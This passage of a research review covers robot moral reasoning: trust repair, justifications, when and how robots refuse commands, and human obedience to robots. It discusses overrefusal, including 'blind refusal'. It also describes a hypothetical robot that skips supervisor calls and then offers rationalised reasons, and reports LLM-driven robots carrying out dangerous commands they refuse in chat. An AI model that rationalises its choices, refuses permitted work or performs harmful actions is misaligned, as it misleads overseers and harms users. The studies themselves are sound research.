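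Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had 44 students go on simulated military scouting missions, led by a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a virtual four-legged robot for the other half. In each mission, an explosive went off a few meters ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner admitted that it had advised the student badly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

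The statement about the sensor combines an excuse with an admission of failure. The statement about the route is a justification, though not a very warm one. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity (whether it followed principles they accepted):

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the partner's statement |
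|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak sensor:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Quickest route:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the statement about the sensor, the ratings for benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After the justification, only the rating for ability improved. Integrity stayed low, and benevolence fell by another half point. The students also liked the partner less when it had put them at risk on purpose.

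The results were about the same for the soldier and the robot, but with 22 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in the mine studies. The partner always made some statement, so it is unclear how much trust would have come back without one after a few minutes of safe walking. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two statements.

The experiment doesn't necessarily contradict Malle and Phillips. The students learned from the justification that their partner had put speed ahead of their safety, and they were the ones who had walked toward the explosive. A justification relies on a ranking of norms, and it works on people who share that ranking. The patient would probably accept that pain relief mattered more than a phone call, but the supervisor might not.

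The reasons a robot gives sometimes make little difference to how people judge it. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* identified five kinds of reason for a robot's behavior: to advance itself, to advance others, or to do what is good, logical or normal. A robot then gave such reasons for morally ambiguous acts. When people saw it on video, the reason it gave had no significant effect on their moral judgments or their trust. When the robot was in the room, people held it less responsible for acts that concerned liberty or oppression if it said it was doing what was normal. People who thought the robot had a different reason from the one it gave preferred to stay farther away from it. Broad appeals to what is good or logical may do little because they don't specify which norm outweighed the broken one.

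The reason a robot gives also has to be one that a robot could have. Vonasch studied a seemingly too-good-to-be-true offer of a cookie that comes with two dollars. The person or robot making the offer said that it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible coming from a robot. They then suspected more hidden risks and bad intentions, trusted the robot less, and were less likely to take the offer. A care robot that says it skipped a task because it was tired would probably have the same problem.

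For some acts, many people can't think of any acceptable justification. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked participants how a robot's deception might be justified. In one story, the robot told a woman something untrue, and 98 participants (58%) gave a common justification. Of these, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. In another story, the robot concealed that it was recording. Only 38 participants (23.6%) gave a common justification, such as security, and 58 said the behavior wasn't justifiable.

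### Apologies and other repairs

A robot with no good justification can still try to repair trust, as researchers call it, by apologizing, denying the act, promising to do better or making up for the damage. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot either broke a principle or did its job badly. Breaking a principle damaged people's moral trust more, and doing the job badly damaged their trust in its performance. After either failure, a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. People inclined to trust others were more receptive to apologies.

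Compensation may repair trust better than words. In the online experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let its human partner down and followed each failure with a repair message. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. Compensation was the most effective repair, raising trust and willingness and reducing discomfort. Unlike an apology, compensation requires the robot to give something to the victim. For example, Robovie, which denied students a $20 prize they had won, could have given them the money.

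Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and found that none of them fully restored trust after three violations, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain people's trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review in which no strategy completely repaired trust in a robot's integrity, but adds that repeated violations may leave too little time for a repair to work. It also cites a simulated emergency in which more people followed a robot out of a building when it tried to repair trust during the violation instead of afterward.

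Researchers disagree about which repair works best after which violation. Sebo (2019) found in *I Don't Believe You* that the effect of a repair depended on how the robot's violation was framed. Kox and colleagues cite studies in which denials worked better after breaches of integrity and apologies worked better after failures of ability, and another study that found the opposite. Even if denials work, a robot that denies something it did would be lying.

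### Building a justification from norms and a plan

A truthful justification has to match how the robot made its decision. Answering blame means referring to norms, so Kasenberg and Scheutz require that a robot store its norms in a form it can communicate. Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot stores its norms this way. Its owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. Because its rule against shoplifting takes priority, it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

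When someone asks why something happened, the program proceeds in this order:

1. It checks whether the thing happened. Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether things could have gone otherwise. Asked why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If there was an alternative, it constructs a plan that leads to it and compares the violation cost of that plan with the cost of what it did.

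The third step produces the justification. When a person asks why it didn't leave the store with everything, the robot says it could have, but "that would have broken more important rules." If the person asks how, the robot says it would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and left. If the person asks which rule this would have broken, it says it would have left with glasses it had not bought. Finally, the person can ask why that would have been worse, and the robot answers that leaving with the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

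The program can also report that an action had no justification. Many people would make up a reason if asked why they bought the glasses, but the robot tells its owner that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, because buying only the watch would have been just as good.

Another part of the program turns formulas into English. The rule against shoplifting is roughly "always not (leave, holding an object, and the object not bought)". The program moves "not" to the front, picks "leave" as the main verb, and attaches the other conditions with "while" and "which" to produce a sentence about not leaving the store while holding anything that has not been bought. This works only for fairly simple rules, and it cannot handle a rule with one statement about time inside another, such as the rule to provide care from each consent until the next withdrawal.

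The method also assumes that the result of every action is certain. At the bedside, the connection might come back in a minute or in a day, so waiting would have many possible outcomes. Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a bad outcome caused by chance. And because the program assumes that the robot chose the best plan under its rules, it doesn't allow for a better alternative, so it can justify what the robot did but has no grounds for an apology.

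### Reasons that persuade without being true

In an online test of this system, 89 people each read one of three versions of dialogues with the shopping robot. The first used the system's own answers. The second gave the same reasons but inserted the raw formulas, so the robot spoke of breaking a rule that began "For every thing, always not leave the store". The third used short, vague answers, for example saying that the alternative would have broken more important rules without naming them.

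The version people read accounted for about 25% of the variation in how well they understood the robot's words, 28% of that in how well they thought they understood its decisions, and 12% of that in how much they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. People trusted the robot more when they read the system's own answers than when they read the raw formulas (p = 0.004). The evidence that they also trusted it more than when they read the vague answers was weaker (p = 0.060).

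The robot bought the same glasses in every version, so the added trust came entirely from how it talked. Some of this is reasonable, since people have little basis for trusting a robot they can't understand. But the clearest difference in trust was between two versions that gave the same reasons in different wording, so good wording might also raise trust in a robot that had done something wrong.

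*When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* describes four experiments with imagined scenarios. People trusted an AI less when it disagreed with them, but their trust fell less when it gave its reasons. The experiments didn't establish whether the advice was correct, so it's unclear whether the remaining trust was deserved. An AI's tone can also affect how people judge it. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people credited a chatbot that sounded competent with more moral agency when the stakes were high, especially if it recommended accepting some harm to prevent more.

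Truthful reasons can even be a disadvantage. In the scouting missions, students had no way to check the explanations they were given, and they ended up seeing the partner that blamed its sensor as far more benevolent than the one that admitted choosing speed. A manufacturer that judged its robots by trust ratings would learn to have them describe their choices as malfunctions. For this reason, Kox and colleagues aim for trust that fits the partner's real qualities, and regard a drop in trust as a sensible response to learning about its priorities.

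Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent justification for almost any act. Philosophers distinguish the reason that moved someone to act from a reason that counts in favor of the act. A language model can give the second kind of reason even when it had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a robot has learned to skip calls to its supervisor because it finishes faster without them. When asked why it gave a patient a painkiller without calling, it uses a language model to answer that the patient was in pain. That is true and may even be a good justification, but a supervisor who believes it was the robot's reason will wrongly expect the robot to call when nobody is in pain.

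A designer can test for this by changing the fact the robot gives as its reason. If the robot still skips the call when the simulated patient is comfortable, pain wasn't the reason. The shopping robot would pass this test, because its program derives its answers from the same rules and priorities that produced the plan. Without the rule against shoplifting, it would take both items and stop citing the rule.

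Even then, the numbers inside a planner may not reflect its designers' priorities. Neufeld and colleagues' merchant had a larger penalty for entering a dangerous area than for missing the market, although its designers ranked the market higher. A robot that based its justifications on those penalties would report its settings correctly but give people its designers' priorities in the wrong order.

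A language model could still phrase the reasons the planner chooses, and it would handle complicated rules better than the "while" and "which" clauses do. The designer would then have to check that the model had not added any reasons, for instance by having a second program list the norms in each sentence and compare them with the planner's list.

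## How a robot should refuse a command

A robot ordered to break a norm can object before it does any harm. Many objections will be undramatic. Scheutz (2016), in *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, describes a forgetful owner who tells an elder-care robot to wash "dirty" clothes that have just come out of the washer. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* traces the need for refusal to human fallibility, since people give confused instructions, fail to pay attention or try to deceive a robot. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* that people who work together usually find out through a "no" that they have misunderstood each other.

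### When to refuse

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. The order might come from a visitor on a hospital ward who tells a robot, "Give my mother another painkiller."

| Condition | What the robot checks | What it could say if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge | Does it know how to fetch and hand over pills? | "I don't know how to do that." |
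| capacity | Can its gripper open the medicine cabinet? | "I can't open the cabinet." |
| timing | Is it free, or is it carrying someone's dinner? | "I can do that in five minutes." |
| social role | Does a visitor have the authority to order medication? | "Only the nurses can ask me for that." |
| norms | Has the supervisor approved this dose? | "I have to ask the supervisor first." |

The visitor does not have the social role needed to give the order, even if the robot is able to carry it out. A nurse would have that role, but the same order from a nurse could still violate a norm.

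The authority to command a robot also has limits. Briggs and colleagues describe a care-home robot that wrongly leaves its post in the common area because a resident asks it to come along. In another example, a contractor asks for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbor's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask for a plank, but the order did not permit the robot to take just any plank.

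Briggs and Scheutz built the conditions into DIARC, the robot architecture that Jackson later used. The rule for adopting an order as a goal is roughly:

obliged(do X) and not permitted(not do X) → adopt X as a goal

A supervisor's order obliges the robot to act, except for some goals that only an administrator can order. The robot may refuse any action that could harm an agent, including itself. In a demonstration, a person told a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to walk forward when it was standing at an edge. It replied that there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that this was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you" and repeated the order, and the robot walked.

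Because the robot gave its reason, the person knew what to change. But none of the rules requires the robot to check whether the person can catch it or intends to, so it would have obeyed a prankster who said the same thing. Taken literally, the safety rule also covers nearly everything, because it applies to anything that could possibly cause harm. It works in the demonstration because the designers listed only a few hazards.

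The order of the checks causes another problem. The program checks whether it knows how to do something before it checks whether it should. If someone ordered it to do something vicious that it had never learned, it would reply only "Sorry, I do not know how to do that," which suggests that lack of knowledge is its only reason to refuse.

### Questions that imply consent

A robot can also seem to accept an order by asking a clarifying question. Jackson describes a person who says "I'd like you to punch the student" to a robot that knows two students. The robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" When the person picks Alice, it refuses because punching her is forbidden. But by asking, it has already implied that it would punch one of them, and its refusal doesn't rule out punching Bob.

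A robot running DIARC would ask which student to punch before considering whether to refuse, because the program that resolved ambiguous words ran before any moral reasoning. Listeners wrongly conclude that the robot is willing to do it, because people normally ask only for information they need, and someone who would never punch a student has no reason to ask which one.

Jackson tested the effect in two experiments with the computer scientist Tom Williams. In one, 60 people read about a robot standing in front of two important laboratory computers. Half imagined telling it to inspect "the computer" and half imagined telling it to destroy "the computer". The robot then asked both groups whether they meant the one on the left or the right. Before and after this exchange, people rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy a computer, and how permissible they thought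 the robot would consider it. Both ratings rose much more in the group that had imagined telling it to destroy a computer.

The other experiment had 58 participants and used videos of a Pepper robot, with "knock over" in place of "destroy". Both ratings rose by about one standard deviation more than in the group that saw the harmless exchange, which is a large effect. The plausible range for each was about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

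The robot's question may not have caused the change in people's views, because the human's order also differed between the groups. Hearing a colleague calmly order the destruction could have changed their minds by itself. Participants may also have inferred that the computers were already broken, which would have changed their view of the facts but not their belief that destroying good equipment is wrong.

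Jackson's repair makes the robot simulate every possible meaning of an order before it speaks. It discards any meaning that it could not carry out or that would break a norm. What it says depends on how many meanings are left:

- If several are left, it asks which of these the person meant.
- If one is left, it announces that it assumes this one and starts work.
- If none is left, it refuses and gives the reason for each.

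When the robot is told to get "the vase" and one vase is plastic while the other is too fragile to move, it says that it assumes the plastic one is meant and that getting the fragile one would require a forbidden state. When it is told to destroy "the notebook", it says that it can't destroy either the green one or the red one.

In a test of the new method, 80 people watched a video in which a man alone in an office tells Pepper to steal "the cash box" for him as a bonus. With the old method, Pepper asked whether he meant the green or the red one. With the new method, Pepper said it could steal neither because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the new method rated stealing the box as less permissible for the robot. The data were about 19 times more likely if the method made this difference than if it made none. For ratings of what the robot itself considered permissible, the data were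 almost 13,000 times more likely if the method made a difference.

The man's order was the same in both videos, so the difference here must come from what the robot said. That removes the main doubt about the earlier experiments. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so we can't tell whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. The old method would also have refused once the man picked a box, but the video stopped before then.

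The test was easy for the robot because the man used the word "steal". Someone who wanted the money would more likely say "get me the cash box", and the robot would have to work out that this was theft.

### Matching the refusal to the request

A robot can refuse a command immediately and still do it badly. Politeness theory, developed by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, explains why in terms of "face", the public image that people want to keep. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's character and desires, and negative face is the wish to act freely. An order threatens the negative face of the person who receives it. A refusal on moral grounds threatens the positive face of the person who gave the order, because it expresses disapproval of what that person wanted.

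Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Williams proposed that a refusal should threaten face in proportion to the gravity of the request. They showed 58 people videos in which Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either for a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. The robot responds with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to…?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to… It's wrong!"). Everyone saw all four combinations and rated how harsh the robot was:

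| | Question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | about right | too harsh |
| Wallet | somewhat too mild | about right |

There was very strong evidence that the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, but only weak evidence that the question was too mild for the wallet. Rebuking the student over the hint was also the only case in which people clearly liked the robot less. A robot that is unsure how serious a request is should therefore start with a mild reply, at least if the aim is for people to like it. Even a violation of a moral norm may call for a mild reply, since cheating at a board game is unfair but few people would want a robot to lecture anyone about it.

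Neither reply changed how permissible people thought the requests were. This fits the experiments on clarifying questions, because "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest that the robot is about to comply.

A later study with 118 people asked whether gender affects these judgments. Jackson and colleagues used a Nao, which they considered less feminine in shape than Pepper. They named it Bob or Alice and gave it a matching voice and blue or pink subtitles. The person making the request was a man or a woman. Ratings of harshness followed the same pattern as before, and gender altered the details:

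- Male participants tended to like the male robot more after a rebuke and the female robot less after the same rebuke.
- Male participants liked the robot more when it refused a man than when it refused a woman. The researchers had expected the opposite.
- Female participants tended to prefer a robot that refused someone of its own gender.

The researchers grouped participants by the genders of the participant, the robot and the requester, which left about 15 people in each group. Several of the patterns appeared only in the overall analysis and disappeared in pairwise comparisons. These patterns are a reason to test refusals with more than one voice, but they are too uncertain to base a robot's design on. Even solid findings would not settle how a robot should refuse, since a female robot that softened its refusals to suit male listeners would be repeating a stereotype.

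### A formula for offense and correction

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, turn the idea of proportion into a formula, which they call naive, in order to find out what it leaves out. The value of a reply is its moral utility plus its social utility:

moral utility = Σᵢ ( |S − Bᵢ| − |S − C| )

social utility = −Σᵢ Iᵢ · F

S is how serious the violation actually is, Bᵢ is how serious person i believes it to be, and C is how serious the reply makes it sound. The moral part therefore measures how much closer to the truth each person gets if they believe the robot. F is the face threat to the violator, and Iᵢ is how much the violator cares about looking good to person i. The sums run over everyone present, including the violator.

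Take the wallet, and suppose that its gravity is 8 out of 10. The student who asked thinks it is 3, and one onlooker thinks it is 7. Let I be 0.5 for both of them and let the replies threaten face by 0, 2 and 5:

| Reply | Gravity it conveys | Moral | Social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The red wallet or the brown one?" | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| "Are you sure you should be asking me that?" | 5 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
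| "You shouldn't ask me that. It's wrong!" | 8 | 6 | −5 | 1 |

As in the experiments, the clarifying question offends nobody but does the most damage. The milder refusal improves the student's view of the act but worsens the onlooker's, because it makes the act sound less serious than the onlooker thought. If the request were trivial, the rebuke would overstate its seriousness, and the rebuke's moral utility would become negative.

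If ten people who already know that the gravity is 8 are also present, they learn nothing from the rebuke, but each adds 2.5 to its social penalty, so its total score falls to −24. Saying nothing would score 0, because it changes no beliefs and threatens no one's face. Under this formula, the robot would keep quiet in front of a crowd, although the crowd might take its silence for agreement. Wen and Williams point out that embarrassment probably doesn't grow linearly with the size of the audience, since losing face before 112 people is hardly worse than before 102.

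Wen and Williams find other complications in the same formula. It treats everyone present alike, but a victim may be relieved that somebody spoke up, or may resent a robot that speaks for them. It also counts all embarrassment as a harm, whereas Confucian ethics values the shame that helps people improve. But a robot that counted shame as a benefit might seek out chances to embarrass people. They also suggest an extra penalty for misstating how serious a violation is, which could be larger for a teacher than for a tour guide.

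The formula also adds a moral quantity to a social one as if they had the same unit. If a designer doubled all the face threats in the example, silence would score better than every reply. S also has to be estimated. Surveys can do this, but the student and the absent owner of the wallet may belong to groups that would give different answers.

### Which reason to give

Sometimes a robot has more than one reason to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) imagine that Alice asks the robot Pepper to bring her Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his computer password. This would be wrong, and Pepper's arms are also too weak to carry the backpack.

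To find out which reason people want to hear, they showed 97 people videos of a Nao standing between two people, one of them asleep. The other tells the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants each saw three of these orders with four possible refusals and picked the refusal they preferred:

| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen |
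|---|---|
| the norm only | 132 |
| the norm and the robot's inability | 126 |
| no reason ("I cannot do that") | 20 |
| the robot's inability only | 13 |

The order made almost no difference to these preferences. Even when the robot was certain to fail, only 5 of 97 choices were for a refusal that cited inability alone. People who wanted the robot to cite only the norm said its aim was irrelevant. Those who wanted both reasons said that users should know what the robot can't do, or that the extra reason would stop the person from asking again. The participants already knew the robot's limits from the instructions and were under no time pressure, so people in a hurry might prefer the shorter answer.

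A robot that gives inability as its only reason for refusing also invites people to work around the refusal. If Pepper says that the backpack is too heavy, Alice can ask for just the laptop. Pepper is also lying if it is strong enough to lift the backpack. The word "cannot" is ambiguous here, because a robot whose program rules out theft is in one sense unable to steal. Saying "I won't, because it's Bob's" would avoid the ambiguity.

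Briggs and colleagues also warn against pretending to accept an order and then not carrying it out. The pretense deceives the person, gives them a false idea of the robot, and may suggest to anyone listening that the order was acceptable.

A robot can refuse a command by citing its role instead of a rule. Hanson and colleagues describe earlier work that compared "I can't obey, because it would be a violation of…" with "If I obeyed, I would not be a good teammate," and found that people's preference depended on the context. A role is a natural reason for some refusals, such as turning down a visitor who orders medication. It seems too weak a reason for refusing to steal, since stealing is also wrong for people who aren't on the team.

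Proposing an alternative probably helps most when the person's goal is legitimate and only the method is bad. In *When Robots Say No*, 54 people read about risky orders, such as carrying a crate above the robot's rated capacity. The robot complied, refused and expressed concern for people's safety, or refused and offered a safer way, such as bringing a dolly. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.84 for complying, 6.11 for the refusal with concern and 6.20 for the refusal with an alternative. Trust hardly differed between the two refusals, and the study did not include a plain refusal for comparison. People judged the refusal with an alternative safest and the refusal with concern most empathic.

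Research on chatbots partly fills that gap. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Offering Alice an alternative would not help her, though, because she wants the password itself.

### Robots that run on language models

Leading language models refuse many harmful requests in a chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models would also refuse when controlling a two-armed robot. The five orders included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a power bank into a pot of water, pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup, and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll.

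| What the model had to do | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| give a user instructions in text | 73% |
| describe its plan as a robot, in text | 84% |
| write a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| steer the simulated grippers from camera images | 19% |
| the same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| steer the real grippers (six models, 612 trials) | 18% |

GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. The list of objects made no difference, so poor object recognition alone does not explain why the models failed to refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and the bleach in 21 of 22 trials with the real grippers and still tried to pour them in 18 of those 21. In the 174 trials where a model obeyed the order about the burner, it never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models cite these dangers in text.

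Household planners similarly failed to apply norms they knew. The timing of the check also matters. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started the task, and in 11 of these the warning sign was already legible in the first picture. Designers should probably have a separate program check each planned action, as Jackson's method simulates an order before replying to it.

The study used one wording for each order. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, and of the 69 refusals to stab it that came before the robot moved, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant. This suggests that some models would have stabbed it if they had been certain it was a doll.

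### The case against refusing

A robot that can refuse commands will sometimes refuse wrongly. In Sun and colleagues' trials, one model controlling the robot's joints refused half of the commands to put a screwdriver into a toaster because it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged. This was sensible, but a robot that needed the same certainty about every appliance would be useless in a kitchen. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence. Models can also refuse to help anyone evade a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd, which *You Shouldn't Have Asked* calls "blind refusal".

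*When Robots Say No* simulated the trade-off using programs that learned when to refuse. With the kinds of users they had trained with, their compliance led to harm in fewer than 2% of risky orders. With unfamiliar users and less reliable estimates of risk, they refused nearly twice as often, but the share of risky orders that ended in harm rose to between 8% and 11%, so refusing more often didn't make up for judging risk badly. Simulated trust also fell from above 0.9 to about 0.5. The trust figures come from equations based on the small survey about crates and similar cases, so they are only a rough guide to how real users would react.

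People may also give in to an unjustified refusal. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans. It obeyed until they chose the red tower, which they had seen it finish building. Then it protested, and if they insisted, it showed distress. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower while others were still standing switched to another tower. Many of them later tried the red one again, but a third to a half of participants gave up before the robot ran out of protests. The researchers find this encouraging because they take it to mean that people listen to robots that object. But knocking down the cans was a legitimate task, and a hidden operator controlled the robot, which had no moral reasoning. A manufacturer could use the same protests to keep people from switching to a competitor's product.

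When a robot refuses a command, the people who most need its help lose the most control. A healthy person whose robot won't fetch a beer can walk to the refrigerator, but a largely immobile patient has to go without unless somebody else is around. Briggs and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes place the standards of an organization or society above the wishes of the person giving the order. This is reasonable when the person wants to harm someone else. It is much harder to defend when a competent care home resident wants to take a small risk with their own health and the home is worried about its insurance.

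A robot could leave users more control by treating most refusals as open to correction, as the Nao did when the person promised to catch it. It would explain its reason, consider new information, and call another person if it and the user still disagreed. Refusals that protect other people from serious harm should be harder to overturn, because a user can give false information. Residents should have a say in deciding which refusals these are, along with the staff and the manufacturer.

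When asked, people mostly say that they want robots to object and explain why. In the study by Hanson and colleagues, 258 of the 291 choices went to a refusal that named the norm. One participant wrote that the robot "should fully explain its actions and reasoning at all times". But these participants, like those who judged the Battleship games and the crates, were judging how a robot refused somebody else. Jackson explains that researchers can't ethically make participants request something they consider immoral. The soda-can experiments got around this by having the robot object to a harmless order, and they recorded what people did when it refused them. We can't learn from the videos what a patient wants to hear from a robot that has just refused them a painkiller.

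## Robots as influences on human morality

When a robot refuses an order, it affects what one person does next. Robots might also change people's conduct more widely, or their beliefs about what is right, by giving orders, outnumbering a person who disagrees, offering moral advice, setting an example or rebuking someone. People can do what a robot says without agreeing with it, and many of the experiments measure only whether they comply.

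### Following a robot's orders

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people will keep giving a stranger what they believe are dangerous electric shocks if a scientist tells them to. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) studied obedience with a boring task instead in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* Participants changed file extensions by hand from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or "Jim", a small Nao robot that a hidden operator controlled. When participants tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on. The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if they objected five times.

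When a human gave the orders, 86% of participants continued to the end, compared with 46% when a robot did. The researchers had told participants twice that they could quit at any time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Some of the 46% may not have been obeying the robot. The researchers noticed that people may take a robot's odd order for a malfunction, or treat a person behind the robot as the real authority.

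Follow-up experiments fit this explanation. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared several machines in the same role. The humanoid robot got 46% of people to continue, a disc-shaped robot 38%, and a computer server with lights 50%. If a server does as well as a humanoid, people are probably responding to the experiment as a whole. But one of the experiments divided only 32 participants among the three machines, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

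*Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb et al., 2025) repeated the file task and found a smaller gap. The robot was obeyed by 63% of participants and the human by 75%, according to SWPS University, and people worked more slowly for the robot. Haring et al. (2021) had human or robot coaches urge people to keep practicing a dull task after they wanted to stop. Civilians continued for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot, and military cadets behaved similarly.

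Renaming files breaks no moral norm. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a task closer to Milgram's, in which a professor or a robot told people to give shocks to someone in the next room. Nobody actually received shocks. Each version had 20 participants, and obedience was very high and about equal in both. According to Science in Poland, 90% followed all the instructions, up to the limit of ten buttons and 150 volts that researchers now accept for such studies.

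This result is alarming but hard to interpret. Since nearly everyone obeyed, the experiment can't show whether the professor has more authority than the robot. Participants may also have obeyed because they trusted the university not to let a robot injure anyone.

Presenting a robot as being in charge can also weaken its influence. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto had a Pepper robot try to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. Half of the 32 participants met Pepper as the experimenter and half as an assistant to a human experimenter. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Pepper was more persuasive as an assistant. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a large robot at a building's exit to direct people. About 60% obeyed, though nobody had told them that the robot had the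 authority to give orders. Those who obeyed thought it less aggressive than those who didn't. They may have obeyed because they trusted it, or they may have judged it more kindly because they had obeyed.

### Going along with a group of robots

People also follow others who give no orders. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many participants repeated it. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues ran a version with small humanoid robots in 2018. Adults went along with a human group but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine did follow the robots, scoring 87% alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers.

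A child who gives a wrong answer aloud may still see which line is longer, and judging the length of a line isn't a moral question. But norms depend on what enough members of a community do and demand. If children count robots among those members, robots in a classroom could make a rare behavior look normal. The experiment does not show whether the children would have kept giving wrong answers after the robots left.

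### Advice against cheating

Rule-based moral advice identifies an act as wrong, while advice based on virtue ethics appeals to the kind of person someone wants to be. Confucian role ethics holds that people become good by meeting the responsibilities of their particular roles, such as parent, student or colleague, so advice based on it describes what someone who fills the role well would do. In *Confucian robot ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) propose role ethics as an alternative to the Western rule-based theories that dominate work on moral machines.

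In *Robots as Moral Advisors*, Kim, Wen and colleagues tested all three kinds in 2021 on 199 US online workers. Participants rolled a virtual die on an outside website and reported the first number. Reporting a one paid 10 cents, and the payment rose by 20 cents for each higher number up to five, but a six paid nothing. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, so participants could lie, but the researchers could compare each group's reports with what a fair die would produce. Before the roll, a Nao robot on video gave participants one of three pieces of advice or no advice.

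| What the robot said about cheating | Reported a five | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 35% | 10% |
| it is "morally wrong behavior" | 38% | 6% |
| it "will make you a cheater" | 48% | 4% |
| a good community member would not do it at other workers' expense | 43% | 4% |
| *expected if everyone is honest* | *17%* | *17%* |

None of the three kinds of advice reduced cheating. If all the liars reported a five, about 22% of people lied without advice and about 38% lied after the warning about becoming a cheater. With around 50 people per group, even that difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues see preliminary evidence for rule-based advice because it did better than the other two kinds, but the group that heard it reported slightly more fives than the group that heard no advice.

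The robot told every participant, including those who received no advice, that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. That was already a moral message of sorts, so the experiment shows only that adding a sentence of advice had no effect. A control group that heard only the rules of the game would have shown whether the first message had any effect.

Kim and colleagues then compared a robot with a human adviser in *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*. Role-based advice reduced cheating when a human gave it, but no advice did when a robot gave it. In 2024, they reported three studies in which a robot's advice again failed to deter cheating, even when the robot was introduced as having moral capacities. The more moral capacity people saw in the robot, the more likely they were to cheat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to psychological reactance,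 the tendency to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. The finding is a correlation, so seeing the robot as moral may not have caused the cheating. It is still a problem for designers who hope that people will listen to a robot because it seems morally competent.

Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) had a better result in a study of charitable giving. University students earned lottery tickets in a laboratory, and a robot then encouraged them to donate the tickets to a charity event for other students at their university. Role-based advice drew more donations than rule-based advice. The role may have mattered here because being a student at a particular university probably means more to people than being a member of a scattered online workforce. The task also differed, since the robot was encouraging generosity rather than trying to prevent a lie.

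A robot's moral language may also take time to influence people. In *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021) suggest that role-based language works better when people can reflect on the principles behind it and practice afterward. People who hear a sentence just before rolling a die have no chance to do either.

### Advice on life and death

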